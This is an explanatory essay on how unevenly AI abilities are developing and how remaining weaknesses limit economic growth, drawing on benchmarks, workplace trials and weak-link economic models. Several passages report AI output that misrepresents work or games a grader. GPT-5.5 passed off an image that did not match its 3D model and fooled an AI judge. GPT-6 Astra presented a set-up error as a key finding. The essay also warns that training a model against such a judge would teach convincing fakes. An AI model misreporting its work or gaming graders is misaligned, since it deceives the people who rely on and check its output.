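Toner said in 2025 that models were becoming harder to hack, but that people who put in the time and effort could still do it. Attackers have access to AI too, and its cybersecurity skills are improving. On Anthropic's version of the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, its specialist model Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws, but if both sides improve together, a company's AI might be no safer than before, even if it gets much better at other tasks.

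### Physical work

Many definitions of AGI now cover only cognitive tasks, often described as anything a person could do remotely. Toner points out that this already assumes a very uneven kind of AI. She also thinks the line between cognitive and physical work is less clear than it looks.

Her husband is a chemist who builds parts for his research, finds out why they don't quite work and builds new ones. On her last visit, one piece of equipment had a takeaway container taped to it. When he worked in Germany, a senior scientist in his laboratory could in theory have advised him by video. By that definition the adviser's job was cognitive, but the advice would have been good because the adviser had handled equipment for 40 or 50 years. Some laboratories are easier to automate. In some materials research, a robot can already mix a compound and measure its properties without help.

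Dealing with people raises a similar difficulty. Models can hold a written conversation with one person very well, but Toner expects a long delay before AI can run a video meeting of people with competing interests as skillfully as an experienced executive can, or build trust with suppliers over years.

Robotics has improved quickly, at least in simulation. In Anthropic's own tests with RoboDojo Sim, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is one of the largest gains in Anthropic's published results, and it weakens the idea that language models improve only at work with words and code. But a simulation includes only the difficulties its designers thought of, which probably leaves out unusual ones such as a taped-on takeaway container.

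### Learning on the job

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these stay fixed in ordinary use. The model can still use whatever is in its context window, the material it can take in at one time. It loses this material when the session ends unless someone saves it, so a user may have to repeat the same correction in the next session.

Models have become better at learning within a session. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 easily took first place on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently AI learns unfamiliar interactive environments. Opus 5 can take in up to a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words.

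That is enough for a long record of past work, and a common workaround is for the AI to keep notes and read them at the start of the next session. Notes can store a customer's address or a rule about formatting. They are less useful for things people learn but can't explain, such as what a particular editor will like. A model that learns a new game in an afternoon is progress towards the continual learning Patel described, but it doesn't yet replace an employee who has gradually become good at the work.

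### A tide rather than a wave, at least for text

If these causes are as important as Toner thinks, AI's abilities should vary a lot between kinds of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026), the largest study of this question, examined whether AI improves at a few tasks at a time or at nearly all of them together. It found less variation than one might expect, partly because of the tasks it covered.

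In a "crashing wave", AI goes from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding within a short time, so the people who do that task have little warning. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually at both short and long tasks. To tell these apart, the researchers looked at how quickly AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, each better model can suddenly do a new range of tasks.

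The researchers began with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers in each occupation do, and kept tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They made 12,078 specific examples from 6,648 of these tasks. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example, and people with relevant job experience gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings. They rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see the work. A 7 meant that the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

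Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The fitted relationship for answers that scored at least 7 is:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes a person would need)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The slope, −0.27, is the important number. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's earlier data on software and research tasks in the same way, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. The table shows what each slope implies if both curves have the same success rate for one-hour tasks.

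| Time a person needs | Success with the MIT slope | Success with the METR slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

In the MIT data, a task that takes a person a thousand times longer is only moderately harder for AI. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and by similar amounts across most types of occupation. In spring 2024, the best models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By summer 2025, the best models succeeded on more than 70%. If that pace continued, models would produce usable answers to between 88% and 97% of such tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this as a fast scenario, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power so quickly.

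The study also shows that time horizons need careful reading, because they can grow quickly while success rates rise gradually. The length of task that AI could handle at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. But doubling a task's length lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points, so four or five doublings of the time horizon in a year raise the success rate on tasks of a given length by roughly nine points.

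This is good evidence that AI improves broadly at written work when it has all the facts, but much weaker evidence about whole jobs, because the design removed most of the difficulties Toner lists. Every prompt contained the information the model needed. The models did not have to open files, use software or ask a client follow-up questions, and their instructions limited them to 700 words. The researchers left out purely physical work, did not test the models against adversaries, and collected their data before the large improvements of 2026.

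### Freelance projects from start to finish

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) keeps more of these difficulties. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals took more than 6,000 hours to complete them and earned over $140,000. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its finished work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, so an agent gets no credit for completing most of a project.

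The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) gives the scores up to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 gives the later ones.

| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent when RLI was released | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
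| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The improvement is large for work of this kind, and Fable 5.2 alone more than doubled the previous version's score. Some of the earlier gains came from a better setup around the models. By July, agents had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second AI that critiqued their work until it passed review. Employers could provide the same setup, so the gains are real, but they don't all reflect smarter models.

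Fable 5.2 still fell short on almost 59% of projects. In the July tests, models did about as well on long projects as on short ones, much as in the MIT study. Models took minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours, but they still could not transcribe a piece of music or play-test a video game, which a skilled person does quickly.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge agreed with people about the overall success rate of older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not match its 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and AI is bad at judging such projects for much the same reasons that it is bad at doing them.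 A developer who trained an AI model to score well with this judge might mostly teach it to make convincing fakes. This is one reason AI judges can't easily solve the problem of work that is hard to check.

### From simple errors to taste

Mollick (2026) had early access to Fable 5.2 and tested it on work from several professions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in November, he called the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. Even on the tasks it covers, he found important gaps, but they were no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts.

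In one of his tests, he asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a games console. As far as he knew, no public instructions existed for doing this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use each part, and wrote six games that ran on the first attempt.

Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had handed this in at the end of a semester. He stopped before the business opened, partly because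 he worried that it would charge customers for a poor product. Fable had also assumed that some of the infrastructure would be easy to set up. Mollick concluded that AI probably can't yet run a business consistently by itself, though he thought he could make a real attempt with a few hours of human work a week.

The clearest gaps appeared in a literature project. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a notoriously hard course at the University of Michigan, with 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked Fable to recreate it as something enjoyable. Fable researched all 35 major works on the reading list, read Auden's published scholarship and had other agents check the facts. Mollick found no major errors and thought the work would have taken people months.

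But Fable's first version was a 15-week course website with tests, which Mollick called "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". When he asked for something beautiful, it produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident interpretations of the poems' rhythm and wording that didn't account for what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but found none of them itself.

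Mollick was not sure how much of this to blame on the AI, since he could have been clearer about what he wanted. A human designer might have asked him, or might have guessed that "fun" ruled out 15 weeks of tests. Either way, the work needed review by someone with taste before it was good.

Another of his experiments went wrong on a larger scale. According to 新智元, Mollick had Fable lead a group of AI agents in building 3D worlds, and they made 328 in the first two days. Many were mediocre, and the teams kept choosing the same subjects, so he told them to stop making new ones and polish what they had. Within days the number of worlds added had fallen from hundreds a day to about ten. The agents he sent to investigate found that Fable had responded by creating a bureaucracy with an 87,000-word rulebook. A good manager would have known when to stop, and when an AI that can coordinate more than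 a thousand agents misjudges an instruction, it can create a huge amount of pointless work.

Mollick's tests reflect one experienced user's impressions, but Epoch AI found similar problems when it tried to automate its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI by the criteria they would apply to an employee. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better at well-defined work such as data analysis than at tasks that involve judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Even with many of Epoch AI's charts to work from, Fable 5.1 produced one that was too cluttered to read easily.

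GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a research task. While running an experiment on other models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader of the report would have had to understand the experiment to realise that the finding was false. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up that tested those two models and four others, found that none met the standard for an employee.

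### Weaknesses that disappear, fall behind or move

Some weaknesses have disappeared. Epoch AI used to include making basic charts in its tests, but Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate this step.

Greenblatt thinks AI's judgement is improving, but much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. He suggests that judgement comes mainly from the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, and that progress there may be two or three times slower than AI progress overall. Reinforcement learning can improve judgement in a particular field, but he doesn't think this carries over well to other fields. Judgement can improve while the gap widens, as Fraser's star illustrates. If AI's strengths rose by three points a year and its judgement by one, the gap would grow by two points a year.

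Weaknesses can also change, because as AI stops making one kind of mistake, people give it larger projects that expose another kind. Checking a model's work used to mean looking for invented facts. In the Auden project, the website was accurate, and Mollick's job was to notice that it was dull.

| What happens to the weakness | The same test a year later | What people still have to do | Example |
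|---|---|---|---|
| It disappears | AI meets the human standard | Little or nothing on that task | Basic charts at Epoch AI |
| It shrinks while strengths grow faster | AI scores higher, but lags further behind its own best work | Much the same work, on fewer cases | Judgement in research |
| It moves | AI passes the old test | A different kind of work | From checking facts to judging whether a course is enjoyable |

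An employer who sees that AI now rarely makes up facts may wrongly decide that it no longer needs supervision, when it needs a supervisor with better taste. Avoiding this mistake requires looking at what people are still doing and asking whether they could stop. Someone who sees that AI's judgement still lags behind its programming ability may wrongly decide that its judgement isn't improving. Repeating the same test every year helps prevent this mistake.

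When one AI weakness replaces another, the new one may be harder for people to deal with. Almost anyone can look up a fact, but only someone who knows how such experiments work would realise that GPT-6 Astra's blank answers came from a mistake in the set-up. If only experts can find the remaining errors, AI could do most of the work while employers still depend on their most experienced staff.

### How a test can make the profile look smoother or rougher

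Researchers who build tests from tasks that AI fails will keep finding failures. Kelly and colleagues chose visual questions that AI had gotten wrong, and Epoch AI dropped the charting task once AI could do it. Both decisions make sense, because a test that every model passes doesn't distinguish between them. But when researchers keep removing the tasks AI can do, AI can seem stuck even if it is improving.

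Leaving out whole categories of work usually makes AI's abilities look more even than they are. Because the MIT study covered only text-based tasks, its success rates fell in a narrow range, from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The repair figure covers the written part of a repairer's job, such as explaining a fault, and not the physical work.

Averages also hide unevenness. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject. GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 166 was the highest at the time, ahead of Fable 5.1's 164. It scored 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A company choosing a coding model by overall score would have picked the one that was worse at software engineering.

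Even a test that aims to cover the whole economy has to decide how much each kind of work should count. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to broad tests such as OpenAI's GDPval and Agent's Last Exam, which choose tasks by share of GDP or from the O*NET catalogue. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and biology, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a reasonable way to track what the best models are worth to the customers who pay most for them, but a poor way to find out whether AI's weak areas are catching up, because those areas are the most likely to be missing.

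The passing mark also matters. In Epoch AI's tests, the best models met 65% of the criteria but failed by the standard of an employee. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier criteria. An average of partial scores will usually look smoother than a list of passes and failures.

Whether a gap is closing can depend on how it is measured. If better models raised the log-odds of success by 3 for both legal work and repair work, starting from the MIT study's rates, the gap between them would stay the same in log-odds but could change in percentage points.

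| | Legal | Repair | Gap in percentage points | Legal failures for each repair failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 49.8% | 69.0% | 19.2 | 1.6 |
| After the improvement | 95.2% | 97.8% | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The gap between legal and repair work has almost vanished in percentage points, but it hasn't changed in log-odds, because the log-odds of success rose by the same amount for both. AI used to fail at legal work 1.6 times as often as at repair work, and now fails 2.2 times as often. Percentage points are a sensible measure for someone who wants to know how many tasks AI can do, but someone who has to pay for each failure should care more about the failure rates.

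Anthropic's published scores for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 allow a rough check on whether the gaps are closing from one model to the next. Eleven tests have comparable percentages for both models, and six of them appear below.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (RLI) | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| Simulated robotics | 27.6% | 64.9% |
| Business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Reading charts | 44.8% | 73.4% |
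| Knowledge work (AA-Briefcase) | 61.5% | 66.1% |
| Using a computer | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| Standard deviation across all eleven tests | 19.3 points | 13.9 points |

The lowest scores rose most, so the newer model's results are closer together. Scores can't go above 100%, which could explain some of this narrowing. But the spread also falls in log-odds, from 0.87 to 0.68, so the ceiling isn't the whole explanation. On these tests, at least, AI is becoming more even as it improves, as Pueyo's drawing suggests and as people who think the weaknesses are temporary would expect.

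Two models provide only limited evidence of a trend, and Anthropic chose which results to publish. Developers also tend to work on whatever popular tests measure, so the gaps may be closing fastest where tests already exist. None of the eleven tests mainly measures whether a model can resist an attacker, remember last month's corrections or notice that a poetry course has become tedious.

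## How much a remaining weakness limits economic output

If AI can do nine tenths of a project, a company might save most of the cost or almost none of it, depending on how much the rest of the project relies on the last tenth. The same is true of a whole economy. Economists have a standard formula for this, and much of the three camps' disagreement is about which numbers to put into it.

### Weak links

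In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after cold weather made a rubber seal, called an O-ring, brittle. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, in which the most fragile part of a process limits the whole. Economists call such a part a weak link, or a bottleneck.

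The usual formula for combining tasks is:

Y = [a₁X₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + a₂X₂^((σ − 1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is output, each X is the amount done of one task, and the weights a₁, a₂ and so on add up to 1. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, meaning that output is zero without it. Output also stays finite as long as one task is limited, even if all the others are unlimited.

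The formula is much simpler when σ is 1/2, because both exponents become −1:

Y = 1 ÷ (a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂ + …)

Suppose a company has only two tasks, designing products and selling them, with equal weights and 10 units of each. Its output is 10. Output rises to 13.3 if AI doubles the amount of design, and to 18.2 if AI multiplies it by ten. Unlimited design would raise output only to 20, because the company would still have 10 units of selling.

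Computers offer some evidence that σ is below 1. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. If tasks are weak links, a task that becomes extremely cheap should eventually take a smaller share of income, and this has happened to computing. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that the share of American business income going to computers rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and then fell to 3.0%, even though chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The figures come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent boom in AI data centres.

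Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. Most estimates of how easily machines substitute for workers lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ for tasks should be lower than these estimates, which include the effect of businesses moving whole tasks from people to machines.

### Where the freed workers go

Imagine an economy of ten equally important tasks, with one person doing each and σ equal to 1/2. AI then becomes able to do unlimited amounts of nine of them. If the nine people it replaces go home, output rises tenfold. If they all join the tenth person, and are just as good at that task, ten people do the work that one did, and output rises a hundredfold.

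More generally, let s be the share of tasks that become unlimited. Those tasks drop out of the formula, because dividing by an unlimited amount gives zero, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s) if labour stays put. If the freed workers spread out over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour, and output rises by 1/(1 − s)². For any σ below 1, the two factors are:

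labour stays put: (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

freed labour moves: (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks that become unlimited | σ = 1/2, labour stays | σ = 1/2, labour moves | σ = 0.3, labour stays | σ = 0.3, labour moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

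Weak links limit the gain in every case, but the gain can still be large. At the historical growth rate of 2% a year, income takes about 116 years to rise tenfold and 233 years to rise a hundredfold.

The growth rate depends on how long the change takes. Suppose AI takes over 90% of tasks in 40 years and σ is 0.3. This alone would raise output by about 2.5% a year if the freed workers did nothing, and by 8.6% a year if they moved to the remaining tasks. Over 40 years, many people would retrain and new workers would choose different careers, so the higher figure is more plausible. If the change took only two years, few office workers could become nurses or electricians in time, so it would be more realistic to assume that the freed workers did nothing.

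AI doesn't need unlimited productivity to produce most of these gains. If σ is 1/2, labour doesn't move between tasks and AI makes 90% of tasks ten times as productive, output rises 5.3-fold, over half of the maximum. Making those tasks a hundred times as productive raises output 9.2-fold. Further improvement in those tasks adds little.

Some of the smallest published estimates assume that labour does not move to other work. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ were 1/2, and by less if σ were 0.3. They also calculate that, with σ at 0.3, unlimited AI for all the cognitive work that people do, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Jones later calculated a gain of 19% even if AI replaces half of all the inputs to the economy, according to Conversable Economist.

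These calculations leave out anything the replaced workers might do next. If cognitive work is one third of GDP, other labour another third and machinery the rest, moving all the cognitive workers into the other jobs would double the labour there. The same formula then gives a rise of about 48%, even with no additional machinery. That is still a modest gain from unlimited cognitive work, but it is more than twice the estimate without the move.

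### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also used a weak-links model to study how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and businesses use whichever is cheaper. To estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far businesses had automated each one in different decades. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

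They also assume that businesses tend to automate the tasks they spend the most labour on. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, since tasks that are hard for people, and so take them a lot of time, are often easy for machines.

The result concerns total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and more machinery don't explain. It grew by 1.2% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Machines received on average 35% of income, so the sum is roughly:

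1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The −0.1% covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of growth, so nearly all the growth came from machines improving faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti then imagined that businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Factories would have had better looms, for example, but clerks would still have typed every invoice. This suggests that AI usually adds more to the economy by becoming passable at a new kind of work than by getting even better at mathematics.

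The 87% figure is fairly fragile. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1, which is still a lot. But if automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that growth depended much on automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic".

### Slow growth or a slow explosion

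In their projections, Jones and Tonetti let automation help produce new ideas, which make more automation possible. They ran the model with two speeds of improvement. Jones's May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gave slightly higher growth rates than the March version of the paper.

| | Automation continues as before | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
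| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in the March paper | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Matching figure in the May talk | 2.6% | 13.0% |
| Outcome in the March paper | Income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |

Infinite income is impossible, so the last entry means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. Even then, the explosion takes decades. Jones and Tonetti expect a mixture of the two cases. Jones also warns that weak links may bring harm sooner even as they delay the benefits, because an attacker has to break only one of them.

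The model also covers cases where some weaknesses never go away. In one version, people always have to do 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. In another, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. But if automation continues at its historical pace, the two versions are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. It would then make hardly any difference to growth this century whether Pueyo or Fraser drew the right picture of AI's future.

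If all machines improve like computers, the last 3% matters much sooner, because it prevents the explosion around 2060. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will take over the tasks that people still do.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects this to happen much faster. After hearing Jones speak, he wrote that growth would reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. The economy would double in less than three years at McCluskey's rate and in less than six at Jones's.

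McCluskey thinks the disagreement is almost entirely about robots. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep some jobs, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building, for at least several decades. McCluskey expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of those jobs that are needed for growth. He thinks that AI that can learn many kinds of work has broken the historical trend, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show it.

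McCluskey also argues that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is too strong, because electricity or land can limit output in the same way, and he expects energy to be a limit after 2030. But an energy limit could rise much faster than a labour limit, because robots could build more power stations, whereas it takes about 20 years to raise and educate another electrician.

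Fable 5.2's large gain in simulated robotics gives his forecast some support. But a robot that can care for a frightened patient at night would take much more progress, and 2030 is only a few years away.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objected to an earlier version of the paper for other reasons. In the model, a new idea makes machines better at every task in the same proportion, so companies can't choose to work on the task that holds them back. In reality, a bottleneck attracts money and talent because solving it is so profitable, much as the inventors of early electrical networks concentrated on the same few problems.

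Coey also suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker whose numbers can grow through investment. Another suggestion is to give AI research its own feedback loop, because the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. These changes would probably all speed up growth, though Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built a model in which research in one field speeds up research in others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

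*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gets a different result for the last few tasks. In its model, AI needs data to take over new tasks, and even if it eventually does every task, the share left to people shrinks more and more slowly. For example, if the share fell in inverse proportion to time, going from 10% to 5% might take ten years, but going from 5% to 2.5% would take another twenty.

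Past automation was slow too. At the average rate since 1950 that Jones and Tonetti estimate, the share of tasks left to people halves about every 41 years, and at the rate for the computer industry it halves in less than 17. Nobody has yet measured the rate for AI across the whole economy, so growth forecasts from these models still depend mostly on assumptions about automation.

### Designing the work around the weakness

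Companies can use AI before it loses its weaknesses by giving people the tasks it does badly. Coey sketches a simple model of this in the essay on jaggedness. In it, a project succeeds only if every step does, and a company can pay to separate the steps and assign each one to AI or a person, whichever is better at it.

Suppose a project has three steps. A person gets each of them right 80% of the time, while AI gets the first two right 99% of the time and the third only 30% of the time.

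| Who does the work | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 29% |
| A person alone | 51% |
| AI does the first step, a person does the other two | 63% |
| AI does the first two steps, a person does the third | 78% |

In this example, AI alone does worse than a person, but the best combination of the two does much better than either. The company gets most of the benefit AI could offer even though the AI's weakness has not improved.

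The third row shows what happens if the company can't separate the last two steps. Coey calls jobs like this "messy". For instance, a manager may learn what a client really wants while checking figures with them, and would miss that information if AI handled the figures. AI helps much less when every bundle of tasks contains something it does badly.

But companies decide how to divide up jobs, and the current divisions were suited to a world without AI. Coey expects large rewards for making jobs less messy. AI might help by predicting which cases it will get wrong and passing them to a person.

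The order of the steps may matter as well. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model companies that let AI do several steps in a row. A company may sensibly give AI a step that a person would do better if the step lies between two that AI does well and handing the work back and forth is expensive. Consistent with this, they find that AI tends to do adjacent steps, and that jobs whose suitable steps are scattered among unsuitable ones use AI less. A weakness in the middle of a process can therefore do more harm than an equally bad one at the end.

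### The tasks left to people

Automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), the quality of a worker's output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks in the job. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the freed time on the remaining tasks.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the model step by step. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. If machines of quality θ take over k of the tasks, output becomes:

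output = θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a worker has 40 hours a week and four tasks, and reaches a quality of 1 on a task by spending ten hours on it. Suppose machines also have a quality of 1.

| Tasks the machines do | Hours the worker spends on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | None | 1 |

Automating two tasks can quadruple output even if the machines are no better at them than the worker was, because the worker can then concentrate on the remaining tasks. If the machines were only 60% as good as the worker was, output would still rise by 44%. The worker's pay may rise too.

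The last row shows why the final task is hard to automate. A worker who spends all 40 hours on one task does it four times as well as before, so a machine that only matched the worker's original quality would cut output by three quarters. But if all the machines reached a quality of 4, output would be 256 with or without the worker, and the company could save the worker's salary. One reader of Imas's essay concluded that workers in such jobs may become increasingly valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

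Gans and Goldfarb find that companies may have to automate several tasks together, so they can end up automating in jumps even if the machines improve smoothly. They also conclude that when tasks depend on each other, common measures of how "exposed" jobs are to AI, which add up the risks task by task, overstate how many workers AI will replace.

The model probably exaggerates the benefit of concentrating. An accountant who spends four times as long on a tax return won't do it four times as well, and some work can't be improved once it is correct. With a more realistic limit on this benefit, the gains would be smaller and the last task would be easier to automate.

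Higher productivity also doesn't guarantee more jobs. Imas gives the example of a company whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten and customers don't want more calculators, the company needs only one worker. If a lower price makes customers buy far more, the company may hire more workers.

The number of tasks in a job matters too. A management consultant might do seven or eight quite different tasks, and a company that automates one of them still needs the consultant for the rest. Long-haul truck drivers mostly drive, so a company that automated driving could save the whole wage, which gives it much more reason to pay for the technology. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers and warehouse workers than about many office workers whose jobs look more exposed to AI.

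### When checking is the weak link

People often have to check AI's work, and this could become the weak link in many jobs at once. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of getting AI to do something falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the result depends on people's limited time and experience. They think people's capacity to check will limit growth more than any shortage of intelligence.

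Suppose a report takes ten hours to write and two hours to check. If AI does all the writing, a person can approve five reports in the time it used to take to write one. A more capable AI won't raise that number unless its work is also quicker to check. Halving the checking time would double it to ten.

Catalini and colleagues divide work according to the two costs:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
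|---|---|---|
| Cheap for AI to do | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive for AI to do | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They point out that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, pictures and short pieces of code, produced results people could check in seconds. Longer projects are more likely to fall into the runaway risk zone, where companies can get the work done cheaply but can't tell whether it is any good.

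Checking limits output only if companies insist on it, and they may prefer not to. Suppose a piece of work has a 2% chance of containing an error that would do $20,000 of damage, and checking it costs $200. The expected damage is $400, so checking is worthwhile. But if three quarters of the damage would fall on other people, the company's own expected loss is only $100, and it saves money by skipping the check. Catalini and colleagues fear that many such decisions would produce an economy with high measured output and growing hidden damage. They recommend making companies liable for more of the harm.

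The supply of people who can check AI's work well may also shrink. Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, so a company that gives all of it to AI may have few experts in twenty years. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. Senior staff who write down what they know also help train the systems that may replace them.

The argument is strongest for work that needs human judgement, such as the research report in which GPT-6 Astra presented a mistake in its experiment as a finding. It is weaker where computers can do the checking. People didn't have to read every line of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to know it was correct, because Lean could verify it. Developers can also build better tests for software, which would make a great deal of work easier to check.

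Using one AI to check another is less reliable. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may have the same blind spots, and the Center for AI Safety's AI judge, which graded too generously, is evidence for this. A company that relied on such a judge would have missed failures and wrongly believed it had removed the weak link.

### A coder, a writer and an AI

People cover each other's weaknesses by working in teams, which tests of a single person or a single AI can't show. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build a model of this at Google DeepMind. In their main example, a coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite. A team's competence comes from the weak-link formula with σ at 1/2, applied to its members' average skills:

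competence = 2 ÷ (1/average coding skill + 1/average writing skill)

The coder and the writer each score 1.8 alone, because one weak skill holds each of them back. Their skills average 5 in coding and 5 in writing, so together they score 5. An AI with a skill of 4 in both scores 4, which is well above either person alone but below the pair.

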